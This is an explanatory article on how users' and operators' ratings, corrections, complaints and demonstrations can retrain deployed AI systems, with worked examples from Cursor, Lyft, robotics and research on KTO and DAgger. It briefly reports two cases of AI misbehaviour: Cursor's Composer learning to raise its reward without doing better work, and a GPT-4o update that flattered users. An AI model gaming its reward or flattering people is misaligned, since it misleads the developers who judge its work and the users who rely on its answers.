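# Letting users and operators help train and retrain deployed AI systems

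## What it means to take part in training a deployed system

Most AI systems now in use are built on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one step of the calculation affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. The developer, the organisation that builds the model and controls its training, gives the model examples, measures how far each output is from the target, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can label an X-ray or continue a sentence. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained at length on text from across the internet, then in shorter stages where people's judgements of good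 and bad answers help determine how the weights change.

A deployed system is an AI system in real use, not one its developer is still building or testing. Users use its outputs for their own purposes, as when a programmer uses code it suggests. Operators run or supervise it in a particular setting, such as a clinic, a shop or a warehouse with robots. Users and operators can take part in retraining, which means changing the deployed system's weights with new data or feedback.

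### Why most deployed models do not learn in use

When someone corrects a chatbot, the correction usually does not change the model's weights. It only becomes part of the text that the model works from for the rest of the conversation. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which a developer trains a system, freezes it on release, and retrains it when its performance drops too far. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score for what it does, but they note that most language-model providers also train on static datasets and release new models every few months.

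Expense explains part of this. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point to the training infrastructure, the risk that new lessons erase old skills ("catastrophic forgetting"), and the new evaluation and safety checks that every update needs. All three work for a company that makes an alternative to retraining, so they have some interest in retraining looking expensive. But Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who are trying to make retraining practical, put even more weight on the checks. They argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the binding constraint on learning in deployment is "loss of certification". Between release and retirement, a model gathers a benchmark report, a review by testers who deliberately attack it, integration tests, and sometimes an outside body's approval. These all apply to one exact set of parameters, so they no longer describe the model once an update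 changes those parameters.

A few deployed systems do keep learning. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, receives over 400 million requests a day. Its developer releases a version, collects reactions and updates it in cycles of one and a half to two hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system for matching drivers with riders that updated itself from the outcomes of its own matches. Behdin and colleagues present both as examples to follow. They also address the safety objection that a developer can exhaustively test a fixed system before release, but not one that keeps changing. They reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed system either decays or needs people to step in. This is a good argument for updating, but a weaker one for letting the system choose when to update, since scheduled retraining also handles a changing world and gives testers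 a definite version to examine each time.

### Four questions about participation

Participation means any act by a user or operator meant to change the system's later behaviour through training. Such acts range from clicking a thumbs-down to running a training job, and they differ in who takes part, what they contribute, whose copy of the model changes, and who decides whether the change goes live.

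Participants may be users, such as a programmer who rejects a suggestion, or operators, such as a radiology department that sends back the scans its software misread. The system also affects people who never use it, such as the patients in those scans. They seldom have their own way to give feedback, and take part only when an operator or developer includes them, for example by putting patients on the panel that reviews an update. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, observe that human input often comes instead from a system's own developers or from crowd workers, although end users are well placed to notice when a deployed system begins to perform worse.

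People's contributions vary mostly in how much effort they take and how much information they carry. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the forms. Passive traces, such as clicks on search results or a purchase history, take the least effort because the system collects them while people go about their business. A rating, such as a star score or a thumbs-down, takes a moment and records displeasure but not its cause. A correction supplies the right answer, as when a doctor relabels an image. In a demonstration, the person does the task and the system learns from the example, as when a supervisor guides a robot's arm through an awkward grasp. The survey also includes rarer contributions, such as rejecting a rule the system has inferred or telling it that its output was right but its reason was wrong. A vote on an update differs from all of these because it concerns a finished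 change. For example, a clinic's staff might run last month's cases through the old and new versions and then vote on whether to switch.

Training a deployed system can change one person's copy or a model that many people share. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines small language models that learn on the job from one person's feedback, which can happen on that person's own device and leaves everyone else's model unchanged. By contrast, GitHub, which owns the coding assistant Copilot, says that training on its users' data will improve the models' performance "for all users". Medical software can fall in between. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade outlet, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants manufacturers to state whether a planned change will be the same for every device on the market or will differ by clinical site or patient. The scope of a change matters because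 something false taught to a shared model reaches strangers who had no chance to object, instead of affecting only the person who taught it.

The developer usually decides whether to put a change live, but that decision can be divided. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) webinar, officials explained that a manufacturer may file a plan describing the changes it intends to make to a medical AI device, the methods for building and testing them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later release any change that follows the plan's methods and meets its performance criteria, without a new review. The FDA therefore sets the limits in advance, and the manufacturer decides whether to release each change within them. An operator with its own copy of the system may make the decision alone. In the design that Behdin and colleagues favour, the learning system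 itself determines when and how to update. Users who rate a model's answers can influence its training without controlling what is released, because the developer can discard their ratings, however many there are.

### What participation is not

Approving or stopping a single action is similar to taking part in training, but it affects only that action. A supervisor can halt a robot, or a clerk can refuse to confirm a payment, and the system will still propose the same thing tomorrow. One control can serve both purposes. A design pattern published by Microsoft for AI products advises designers to let users edit a faulty output and to make clear that the edit will also serve as feedback for the system's learning over time. An edit that isn't used as feedback corrects only that output.

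Memory and instructions also change a model's behaviour, but they don't change its weights. An operator can add a sentence to the instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. Tablan and colleagues give a frozen model an external store of plain-language rules, drawn from its past successes and failures, which it searches during later tasks. The result may look much like retraining from the outside, but a person can read and delete a stored rule, while a lesson spread over billions of weights is far harder to find or remove.

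Before release, developers pay annotators to label data and rank answers, using some of the same buttons that users press later. These annotators work for the developer, usually following its written guidelines, on a system that nobody depends on yet. Users and operators, by contrast, have a stake in what the system does next, which makes their knowledge valuable but also gives them reasons to slant what they teach it.

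Reporting a fault differs from taking part in training because the person reporting it leaves the developer to decide how to fix it. The developer's engineers may retrain the model, or they may find a broken database link and leave the weights unchanged. But a complaint can also become training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use support conversations to improve its models if the user's training setting is on.

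### Hard cases

The word "meant" in the definition matters most for users whose conversations go into training by default. GitHub trains on data from individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out, and it calls staying in "participating". The data includes inputs, outputs, code snippets, file names, navigation patterns, thumbs ratings, and a record of which suggestions people accepted or modified. Business plans are exempt. The policy took effect on April 24, 2026, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers of leading models and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that four appear to include children's chats.

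A person who has never heard of the setting is a source of training data, not a participant, whatever the company calls them, because they have done nothing meant to change the model. Someone who reads GitHub's notice and leaves the setting on so that the tool will improve does take part, through passive traces. Both leave identical records, which the training process treats identically, so concerns about data quality apply to both. They differ in whether they consented and whether they had any chance to hold something back or choose what to teach the model.

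Ratings raise a smaller version of the same difficulty. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training can still click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI may train on the entire conversation as a result. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for the chatbot Claude, in which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Clicking is a form of participation, at least for someone who knows that it can lead to training, but it gives the company much more than the one judgement the person meant to give.

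An operator can also fine-tune a private copy, which means giving a finished model some further training on its own examples. An insurer might do this with ten thousand letters that its best staff wrote. This easily fits the definition. The operator contributes demonstrations, only its own copy changes, and it decides when the new version goes into service. The operator's role is less clear, because it now does part of a developer's job for that copy. This normally leaves the shared model unchanged. OpenAI does not use its business customers' data to improve its models by default, but it lets organisations opt in to sharing their feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data. An insurer that opts in takes part in training twice, and the results affect different people each time.

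The method of Liu and colleagues is close to the boundary between retraining and memory. Developers often ship a model in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of a few permitted values. The rounding leaves a small unused interval around each value, and the method trains new facts into those intervals only. Rounding the weights again gives back exactly the file that the developer released, and the operator can remove the update by subtraction, much as one deletes a note. The method is still retraining because it changes the weights that produce the answers. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the released model's test results carry over to the updated model.

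### The refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model as its refund assistant. The assistant reads customers' claims, checks them against the order records, and pays or refuses. After a good first year, the shop starts sending some orders in two parcels from two warehouses. The assistant treats the first parcel's delivery scan as proof that the whole order arrived, so it refuses customers who truthfully report that the second parcel never came. Nobody has altered the model. Its errors come from drift, which is change in the world after training that makes a model's learned patterns less accurate. The shop is the operator, and the developer is a separate company that controls the weights and supplies the same model to other shops.

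The customers are users, and they want refunds. Those with a missing parcel will justifiably give a refusal a low rating, but a customer who received both parcels and made a false claim will also rate it low. A model trained on these ratings alone learns to pay claims whether or not they are valid.

The shop's staff want fewer complaints. They can overrule the assistant when it refuses a refund, but they mostly see cases where the customer wrote back angrily. The assistant could learn from their corrections that a second, ruder message gets a refund. Customers who gave up after the first refusal never reach the staff, and their cases look settled in the records.

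Managers want lower costs. Spending on refunds, the figure they watch most closely, fell in the month when the fault began, so by that measure the fault looks like an improvement. If they could vote on the next update, they would have some reason to favour the version that refuses more, at least until the lost customers showed up in the sales figures.

The developer controls the model's weights and has different concerns. An update has to pass the developer's tests without making the system worse for other shops, which may ship every order in a single parcel. The developer might not think a fault that affects one class of orders at one client is worth a new round of evaluation.

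Tablan and colleagues point out that ordinary work already yields signals a system could learn from: whether the customer accepted the solution, whether an employee had to edit the draft, whether the result passed a compliance check. In the shop, those signals can conflict about the same claim. Their experiments were set up to avoid this problem. A benchmark compared the final state of a simulated bank's database with a known correct answer, so the feedback was always right. The shop has no known correct answer to check against. Whether the second parcel arrived is a matter of fact, but no party's reaction measures it directly. The customers know which parcels are missing, only the developer can change the weights, and who should retrain the assistant remains an open question.

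## How reactions and corrections change a model

Training adjusts a model's weights through arithmetic, so to train on a customer's annoyance with a refund assistant, the developer has to convert it into something the arithmetic can use. This can be a score for what the model did, a label marking one answer as better than another, or an example of what the model should have done. Developers have used all three. A code editor scores its suggestions by whether programmers accept them, chatbot researchers turn complaints and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings into comparisons between answers, and robot engineers record what a person does after taking the controls. Each conversion keeps only part of what the person meant, and the developer chooses which part.

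### Acceptance as a reward

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the predicted edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the problem as knowing when not to make a suggestion. A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next, so it should suggest nothing. GitHub's Copilot once handled this with a separate filter, which the programmer Parth Thakkar uncovered in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion,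 and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used reinforcement learning, in which the score for each action is called a reward.

Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then showing the suggestion earns on average:

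0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of +0.15, so the model does better by showing it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection gives an average of p − t, where p is the chance of acceptance. Programmers therefore decide whether each suggestion was welcome, but the company sets how many rejections one acceptance offsets. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the suggestion's size and the model's ability to jump to other places in the code and make further suggestions there.

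To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the model takes action a when someone's code is in state s, where the action is either a particular suggestion or silence. For each action, the calculation finds the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely. It multiplies this direction by the reward R and averages over many requests:

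change in weights ∝ average of [R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s)]

When a programmer accepts a suggestion, training changes the weights to make that suggestion more likely, with a strength of 0.75. A rejection makes it less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If four programmers in the same situation see the same suggestion, and one accepts it and three reject it, the effects cancel out, which matches the 25% threshold. Showing no suggestion has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the weights directly. But it becomes more likely whenever rejections make suggestions less likely, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

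The formula holds only if the current model chose the actions. Once the weights change, the stored reactions are to the previous model's actions, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can calculate the next step. This is why Tab's cycles last two hours or less. Because release is part of training, programmers are always using a version that is still being trained.

The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. These are the company's own figures, and Jain gives neither the starting acceptance rate nor any measure of whether the accepted code was good. The reward described above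 would count a suggestion as a success even if the programmer accepted it and then rewrote most of it.

### A new version every five hours

Composer, another of Cursor's models, is an agent that does larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project while the programmer gives instructions and checks the results. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor extended Tab's method to Composer. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated projects. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but the person is much harder to simulate, and training on real users makes that unnecessary.

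At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and distils them into rewards. It then calculates new weights and runs the updated model through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the model does not perform significantly worse on cases it used to handle well, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

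Speed matters here for the same reason as with Tab. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy even when the data come from the current model, so each update needs a large batch. Training on data from an older model would be harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The regression check protects users only on the kinds of task it covers. Suppose the refund assistant's developer ran a similar check using test cases it wrote before the shop began splitting orders. A version that refused refunds to every customer with a missing second parcel would pass.

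Cursor also ran A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given the old version and users given the new one. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own results, and Jackson and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better measure than whether the programmer accepted it, because the programmer has had time to discover problems. But the reward is also based partly on edits, so the test may partly measure what training directly rewarded. Composer did learn some ways to raise its reward without doing better work.

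It is unclear whether the loop still runs. Cursor's product page *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes it in the present tense, with an improved version going out several times a day, but the page is undated and the sentence closely resembles a summary of the March post. In a thread on the company's forum, *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, a reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff says that work on training Tab continues but doesn't mention the two-hour cycle. SpaceX has since acquired Cursor, which announced the deal's completion on August 14 (Cursor, 2026). That week the two companies released a joint model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributes the model's abilities to curated data, examples generated by an earlier model, and reinforcement learning on a range of tasks, and doesn't mention live reactions. The editor became Grok Build on November 30,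 according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The loop was probably still running when the Composer 2.5 page went up, but none of these announcements shows that it continued under the new owner.

Few deployed systems have enough users to learn this way. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys reinforcement learning in systems that try to influence or support people, such as phone apps that send health prompts. An app like this may have only a few chances a day to learn from each person, and someone who finds the prompts irritating can delete it. For these settings, the survey describes a slower cycle in which the system learns what it can during use, and people then analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next deployment. Similarly, one shop using the refund assistant might produce only a few hundred disputed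 claims a month, so the assistant's developer would have to store the reactions and train on them in batches.

### Ratings as preferences

A thumbs-down on a long answer doesn't show what a better answer would have been. This makes it hard to use in preference tuning, which trains a model to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The standard methods start from pairs of answers to the same request, with an annotator picking the better one in each pair. Users normally see only one answer, and they either rate it or move on.

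*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training objective that needs only single answers marked as good or bad. It is named after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain matters less than the one before. The method applies this idea to a model's answers.

The developer first keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. For a request x and a rated answer y, the method then compares how likely each version is to give that answer:

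r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. When training starts the two are identical and r is zero. If the new model becomes more likely to give the answer, r turns positive. The method also estimates z, the average of r over the answers that the new model now tends to give, which measures how far the model has moved from its old behaviour overall. Each rated answer then receives a value v:

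thumbs-up: v = λ₊ × σ(β(r − z))

thumbs-down: v = λ₋ × σ(β(z − r))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The developer sets β, which controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs, which determine how much approved and disapproved answers count. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average value.

For a thumbs-up with β and λ₊ set to 1 and z set to 0, the answer's value is 0.5 before training. The value rises to 0.67 if the model becomes twice as likely to give the answer, 0.80 if it becomes four times as likely, and 0.89 if it becomes eight times as likely, so each doubling adds less than the last. A thumbs-down works in reverse, so halving the answer's probability raises the value from 0.5 to 0.67.

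Subtracting z discourages crude changes. If the model makes a popular answer more likely by shifting its behaviour everywhere, perhaps by becoming wordier, z rises along with r and the value hardly improves. To raise the value, the model has to learn something more specific to the answers that people liked.

If angry customers rate far more often than satisfied ones, the developer can use the λs to give each thumbs-up more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that their method could match pair-based training even after they discarded up to 90% of the approved examples. They also found that it matched or outperformed pair-based training across models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

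However, much of this evidence comes from pairs of answers that annotators had compared. The researchers split up the pairs, marking the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. Ratings from live users are noisier, and a GPT-4o update trained partly on such ratings flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days in April 2025. The levelling-off offers some protection against stray clicks, because a rating that is very hard for the model to fit soon has little effect on the weights. But some correct ratings are also hard to fit, and the method can end up ignoring those too.

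### Complaints as preferences

Users also explain what was wrong when they ask again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages were renewed attempts that contained some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of users' messages. A system that learned only from praise would therefore miss most of the feedback in these conversations.

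The first method turns each complaint into a pair of answers for training. The model receives its unsatisfactory answer and the user's follow-up, then writes a new version. The new version is labelled as preferred and the original as rejected. A language model also summarises the user's past conversations in a short "persona", for example that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence, so that training can link the preference to the kind of person who holds it.

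Jin and colleagues then train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common pair-based method. With r defined as before, but with the persona added to the request, training raises:

log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻))

where r⁺ belongs to the preferred answer and r⁻ to the rejected one. The model improves its score by widening the gap between them. In KTO, z does the job that the rejected answer does here.

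A second method covers the many requests that get no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to the request, and a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, rates each one, taking the user's persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The pair therefore reflects the reward model's estimate of what the user would have preferred, since the user never judges any of the answers.

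Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Jin and colleagues compared both with versions that had less information about the user. For one test, they held back conversations from 100 WildChat users and used an OpenAI model to judge whether each user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a standard test on general requests not tied to a particular user.

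| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the user's comment | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites made with the user's comment | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on rewrites raised the first score by 19.5 points, but 13.8 of those points came from rewrites that didn't use the user's comment. Using the comment added the other 5.7 points, and the persona added 3.4 in the other method. On AlpacaEval, the comment and the persona each added less than a point. What these users revealed about themselves helped the model serve them and people like them, but did little to improve its answers to requests in general. If that pattern holds elsewhere, it favours training a personal copy over training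 a shared model.

Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare answers for 50 conversation turns each. These raters preferred the newly trained models to the original Llama model about 73% of the time. This confirms that the training helped, but it doesn't show that the users' comments were the reason, because the comparison was with a model that had none of the new training.

The researchers discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training on complaints raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 points without it. According to Jin and colleagues, the raw conversations include harmful feedback and comments that contradict the user's earlier request. Nearly all the benefit thus depended on using another model to select which users' feedback to train on, and the developer chooses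 that model.

The number of contributors also mattered. Data from 1,268 users with a few interactions each produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This is a reason not to rely on two or three staff members who happen to correct the refund assistant often.

Another experiment tested whether people can help train a model without knowing the right answer. Simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution contained an error, but not how to fix it. After training on 10,000 such solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users took their objections from errors that human annotators had already identified, so their feedback was vague but nearly always correct, whereas feedback from real users is often both vague and wrong.

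These experiments all used fixed training data, not new conversations with the model as it learned. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's side of each conversation with answers from Llama, so some users' complaints referred to an answer that the model in training had not given. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that continually learns from its own conversations, but they have not tested one.

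### Taking over from a robot

Ratings are of limited use for training a robot arm that keeps dropping parcels, because the arm can move in countless ways and a thumbs-down rules out only one. A demonstration is more informative. The system records the camera footage and how the person moved the arm, and the robot learns to make the same movements in the same situations. Engineers call this behaviour cloning.

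Copying becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, because small errors build up. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left of where the demonstrator would have held it, the recordings contain no example of how to recover, because the demonstrator never made that mistake. The robot responds badly and ends up in a position even less like those in the recordings.

Suppose a task has T steps, and the robot departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε at each step when it is in situations the demonstrator would have met. A single departure can spoil all the remaining steps, leading to as many as T wrong steps. The robot has T opportunities to depart, so on average it can take up to T²ε more wrong steps than the demonstrator. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that allows up to 10 extra wrong steps. Doubling the task's length raises the figure to 40.

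Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. An expert reviews the situations it got into, including its mistakes, and gives the right action for each. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the robot and repeats the process. Over time, the training data include more of the robot's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

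Under DAgger, the best version trained along the way takes at most about uTε more wrong steps than the expert, plus a constant that does not grow with the task's length. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the robot itself gets into, and u is the most wrong steps that one wrong action can add if the expert acts correctly from then on. If u is 5 in the 100-step task, uTε is half a wrong step, compared with 10 under copying. The guarantee requires many rounds of correction, roughly in proportion to uT. The advantage over copying also depends on mistakes being recoverable. A robot that drops a glass has no correct next move to learn, and in such tasks u can be as large as T, which removes the advantage.

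Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game with a human player as the expert. A model trained only on the player's demonstrations barely improved with more laps, because good laps are much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the model trained with that method could keep its kart from falling off the track.

DAgger is difficult for the expert, who has to say how to steer without being in control. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019), the expert instead watches and takes control when the situation looks dangerous, and the system learns from what the expert does before handing control back. This suits an operator who already supervises a robot and would have stepped in anyway, but the system receives corrections only for problems the operator notices.

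Staff who overrule the refund assistant's refusals are in the same position as the expert in DAgger. Their corrections address mistakes the assistant actually made, which makes them more useful than a set of example letters. But DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert labeling the full range of situations the learner gets into, and nobody labels the refusals that customers accept without complaint.

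Recent robot systems combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on jobs such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. A person watched the robot practise and took over with a hand controller when it got stuck. The system trained on these corrections, the initial demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. A separate image classifier labelled each attempt as a success or failure. The person stepped in often at first and less often as the robot improved. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

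Part of that advantage comes from the reward, which depends on whether the module ends up in its slot. The robot can therefore discover a quicker movement than the one it was shown, whereas a robot that only imitates also learns the person's hesitations and detours. However, these were laboratory tasks, and the people at the controls were experienced at teaching robots.

In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related method to more ordinary work. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The company's robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, and human operators took over when the robots made mistakes. A second model estimated how far each attempt was from success. The training process used these estimates to mark each of the robot's actions as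 better or worse than expected, and the robot learned to produce the better ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

Those gains come from practice and corrections together, so it is unclear how much the operators contributed. Training marked the robot's own actions as good or bad according to the estimates, but marked every human correction as good, on the assumption that an expert operator's corrections are sound.

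## Arguments for letting users and operators take part

When Physical Intelligence marked every human correction as good, it assumed that the person at the controls knew something the robot did not. Much of the case for participation rests on that assumption. A separate argument is that people who have to live with a system's decisions should have a say in them, even if their say doesn't make the system more accurate. The two arguments face different objections and don't always favour the same people, though they are easy to confuse because one thumbs-up button can serve both.

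### The argument from knowledge

The argument has four premises:

1. Deployed systems fail in ways that testing missed.
2. Users and operators see these failures first.
3. Their reactions carry what they have seen.
4. Training on those reactions improves the system.

Anyone who accepts all four has to conclude that a developer who discards people's reactions leaves the system worse than it could be.

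Behdin and colleagues argue that testing can't catch everything because a system's surroundings change after release in four ways. The system's own actions can change them, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like. Outside events can also change them, such as the turn of the seasons, wear on parts or new regulations. The goals can change because the people in charge want something different. Finally, the system can encounter situations that no finite training period included, such as rare disasters that it treats as impossible because none occurred during training.

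A checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn, but other systems may need to keep learning even after broad training. Behdin and colleagues argue that a factory arm that only repeats one movement still wears down and drifts off target. They also simulated a pendulum with a slowly rusting joint. A controller trained only once failed as friction built up, while one that continued learning kept performing well. Because they designed the pendulum to rust, the simulation shows that a system that stops learning can get worse, but not how often this happens in practice.

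Unlike the other changes, a change of goals does not show up in sensor data. Suppose the refund shop decides it would rather pay a few false claims than refuse honest customers. The parcels and claims look the same as before. Only people at the shop know the goal has changed, so the system has to learn about it from them.

There is evidence that operators can misjudge even people they deal with every day, so the claim that users and operators see failures first is less obvious than it sounds. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with a Pittsburgh food charity whose staff had assumed that volunteer drivers cared most about short trips. When the volunteers recorded their own priorities, several gave recipients' needs as much weight as driving time. One employee reflected that she probably heard mainly from the people who complained. The refund shop's staff have the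 same problem, and only someone comparing claims with warehouse records would see that all the wrong refusals involve split orders.

### What Lyft's system learned from

Behdin and colleagues argue only for "measurable" deployment, where the system still receives a score for its actions after release and the developer can trust that score. They concede that these conditions often don't hold. A robot vacuum cleaner is surrounded by instruments in the factory but gets only occasional feedback in a home. A worn sensor can register events that never happened, which corrupts what the system learns. Yet they count revenue, click-through rates and acceptance rates among the reliable scores that companies already have.

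One of their two commercial examples is Cursor's Tab model, whose users accepted a larger share of its suggestions after training. The other is Lyft's matching system, which has to decide every few seconds which free driver should collect which waiting passenger. Sending the nearest driver looks sensible, but it ignores where the trip will leave that driver afterwards. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe Lyft's solution. The system keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much a driver in situation s can expect to earn over the next few hours, where s includes the place, the time, and local supply and demand. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is $225. Each match then corrects the estimate:

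V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s)]

r is the fare, s′ is the driver's situation at the destination, and d is the length of the trip. The factor γ discounts later earnings, and α sets how far one match can move the estimate. Suppose a trip from Oakland pays $45 and ends where a driver can expect to earn another $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $245. If the current estimate is $225 and α is 0.1, the estimate rises by $2. It falls when drivers sit idle. The system scores every possible match by a similar gain over the estimate, allowing for cancellations, and picks the set of matches with the highest total.

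Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off across all its regions for a month. It couldn't give the system to only half its passengers, because drivers it had moved to better places would serve the other half too. While the system was on, the share of requests with no available driver fell by 13%, the share that riders cancelled fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and adopted the system everywhere in 2021.

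The system learned from fares, not from anyone's opinion. Riders gave star ratings, but Lyft used them to judge the experiment, not to train the system, and riders were not trying to teach the algorithm anything when they booked trips. Lyft's results therefore support the claim that learning in use can improve a system, but they don't show whether people's reactions contain the knowledge it needs. They even suggest a rival policy, in which a company that can record the outcome directly leaves people's judgements out.

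The results are also weaker evidence for constant learning than Behdin and colleagues suggest. Lyft compared its new system with an older matching method that did not look ahead to a driver's later earnings. Earlier systems at other companies had estimated those earnings from past trips and kept the estimates fixed for perhaps a week at a time. Lyft didn't test a system like that, so its experiment can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of updating continuously.

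Lyft was cautious about the updating, too. Azagirre and colleagues write that "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself". Lyft rejected deep neural networks for estimating driver values because it found them too opaque for such a critical component. An early version overlooked some complications of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases. Engineers had to find and fix those problems, which learning from fares alone had not corrected.

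Behdin and colleagues themselves give people a small role because they think waiting for human experts loses performance. The four sources of change they describe support participation only if people also know something that the score doesn't measure.

That claim is more plausible where the outcome isn't recorded automatically. Lyft can learn most of what it wants to know about a trip from the fare, but no instrument records whether a chatbot's summary left out the point that mattered to the reader. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, users' comments did contain knowledge, though most of it was about the users themselves.

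### Lessons kept as text

Even when people notice a failure and describe it well in their corrections, the developer can act on those corrections without changing the model's weights. Tablan and colleagues tested this with 97 requests from bank customers, who were played by another model. The model being tested had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. Each request came up four times, so that a lesson from one attempt could help with the next.

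In one version of the experiment, the model learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. It then wrote a short rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", and stored it in a searchable collection for later conversations. A control version could search the bank's documents but stored no rules. The researchers also gave each model the finished rules the other had written from corrections.

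| Model | Stored lessons | Success rate per attempt | Requests solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
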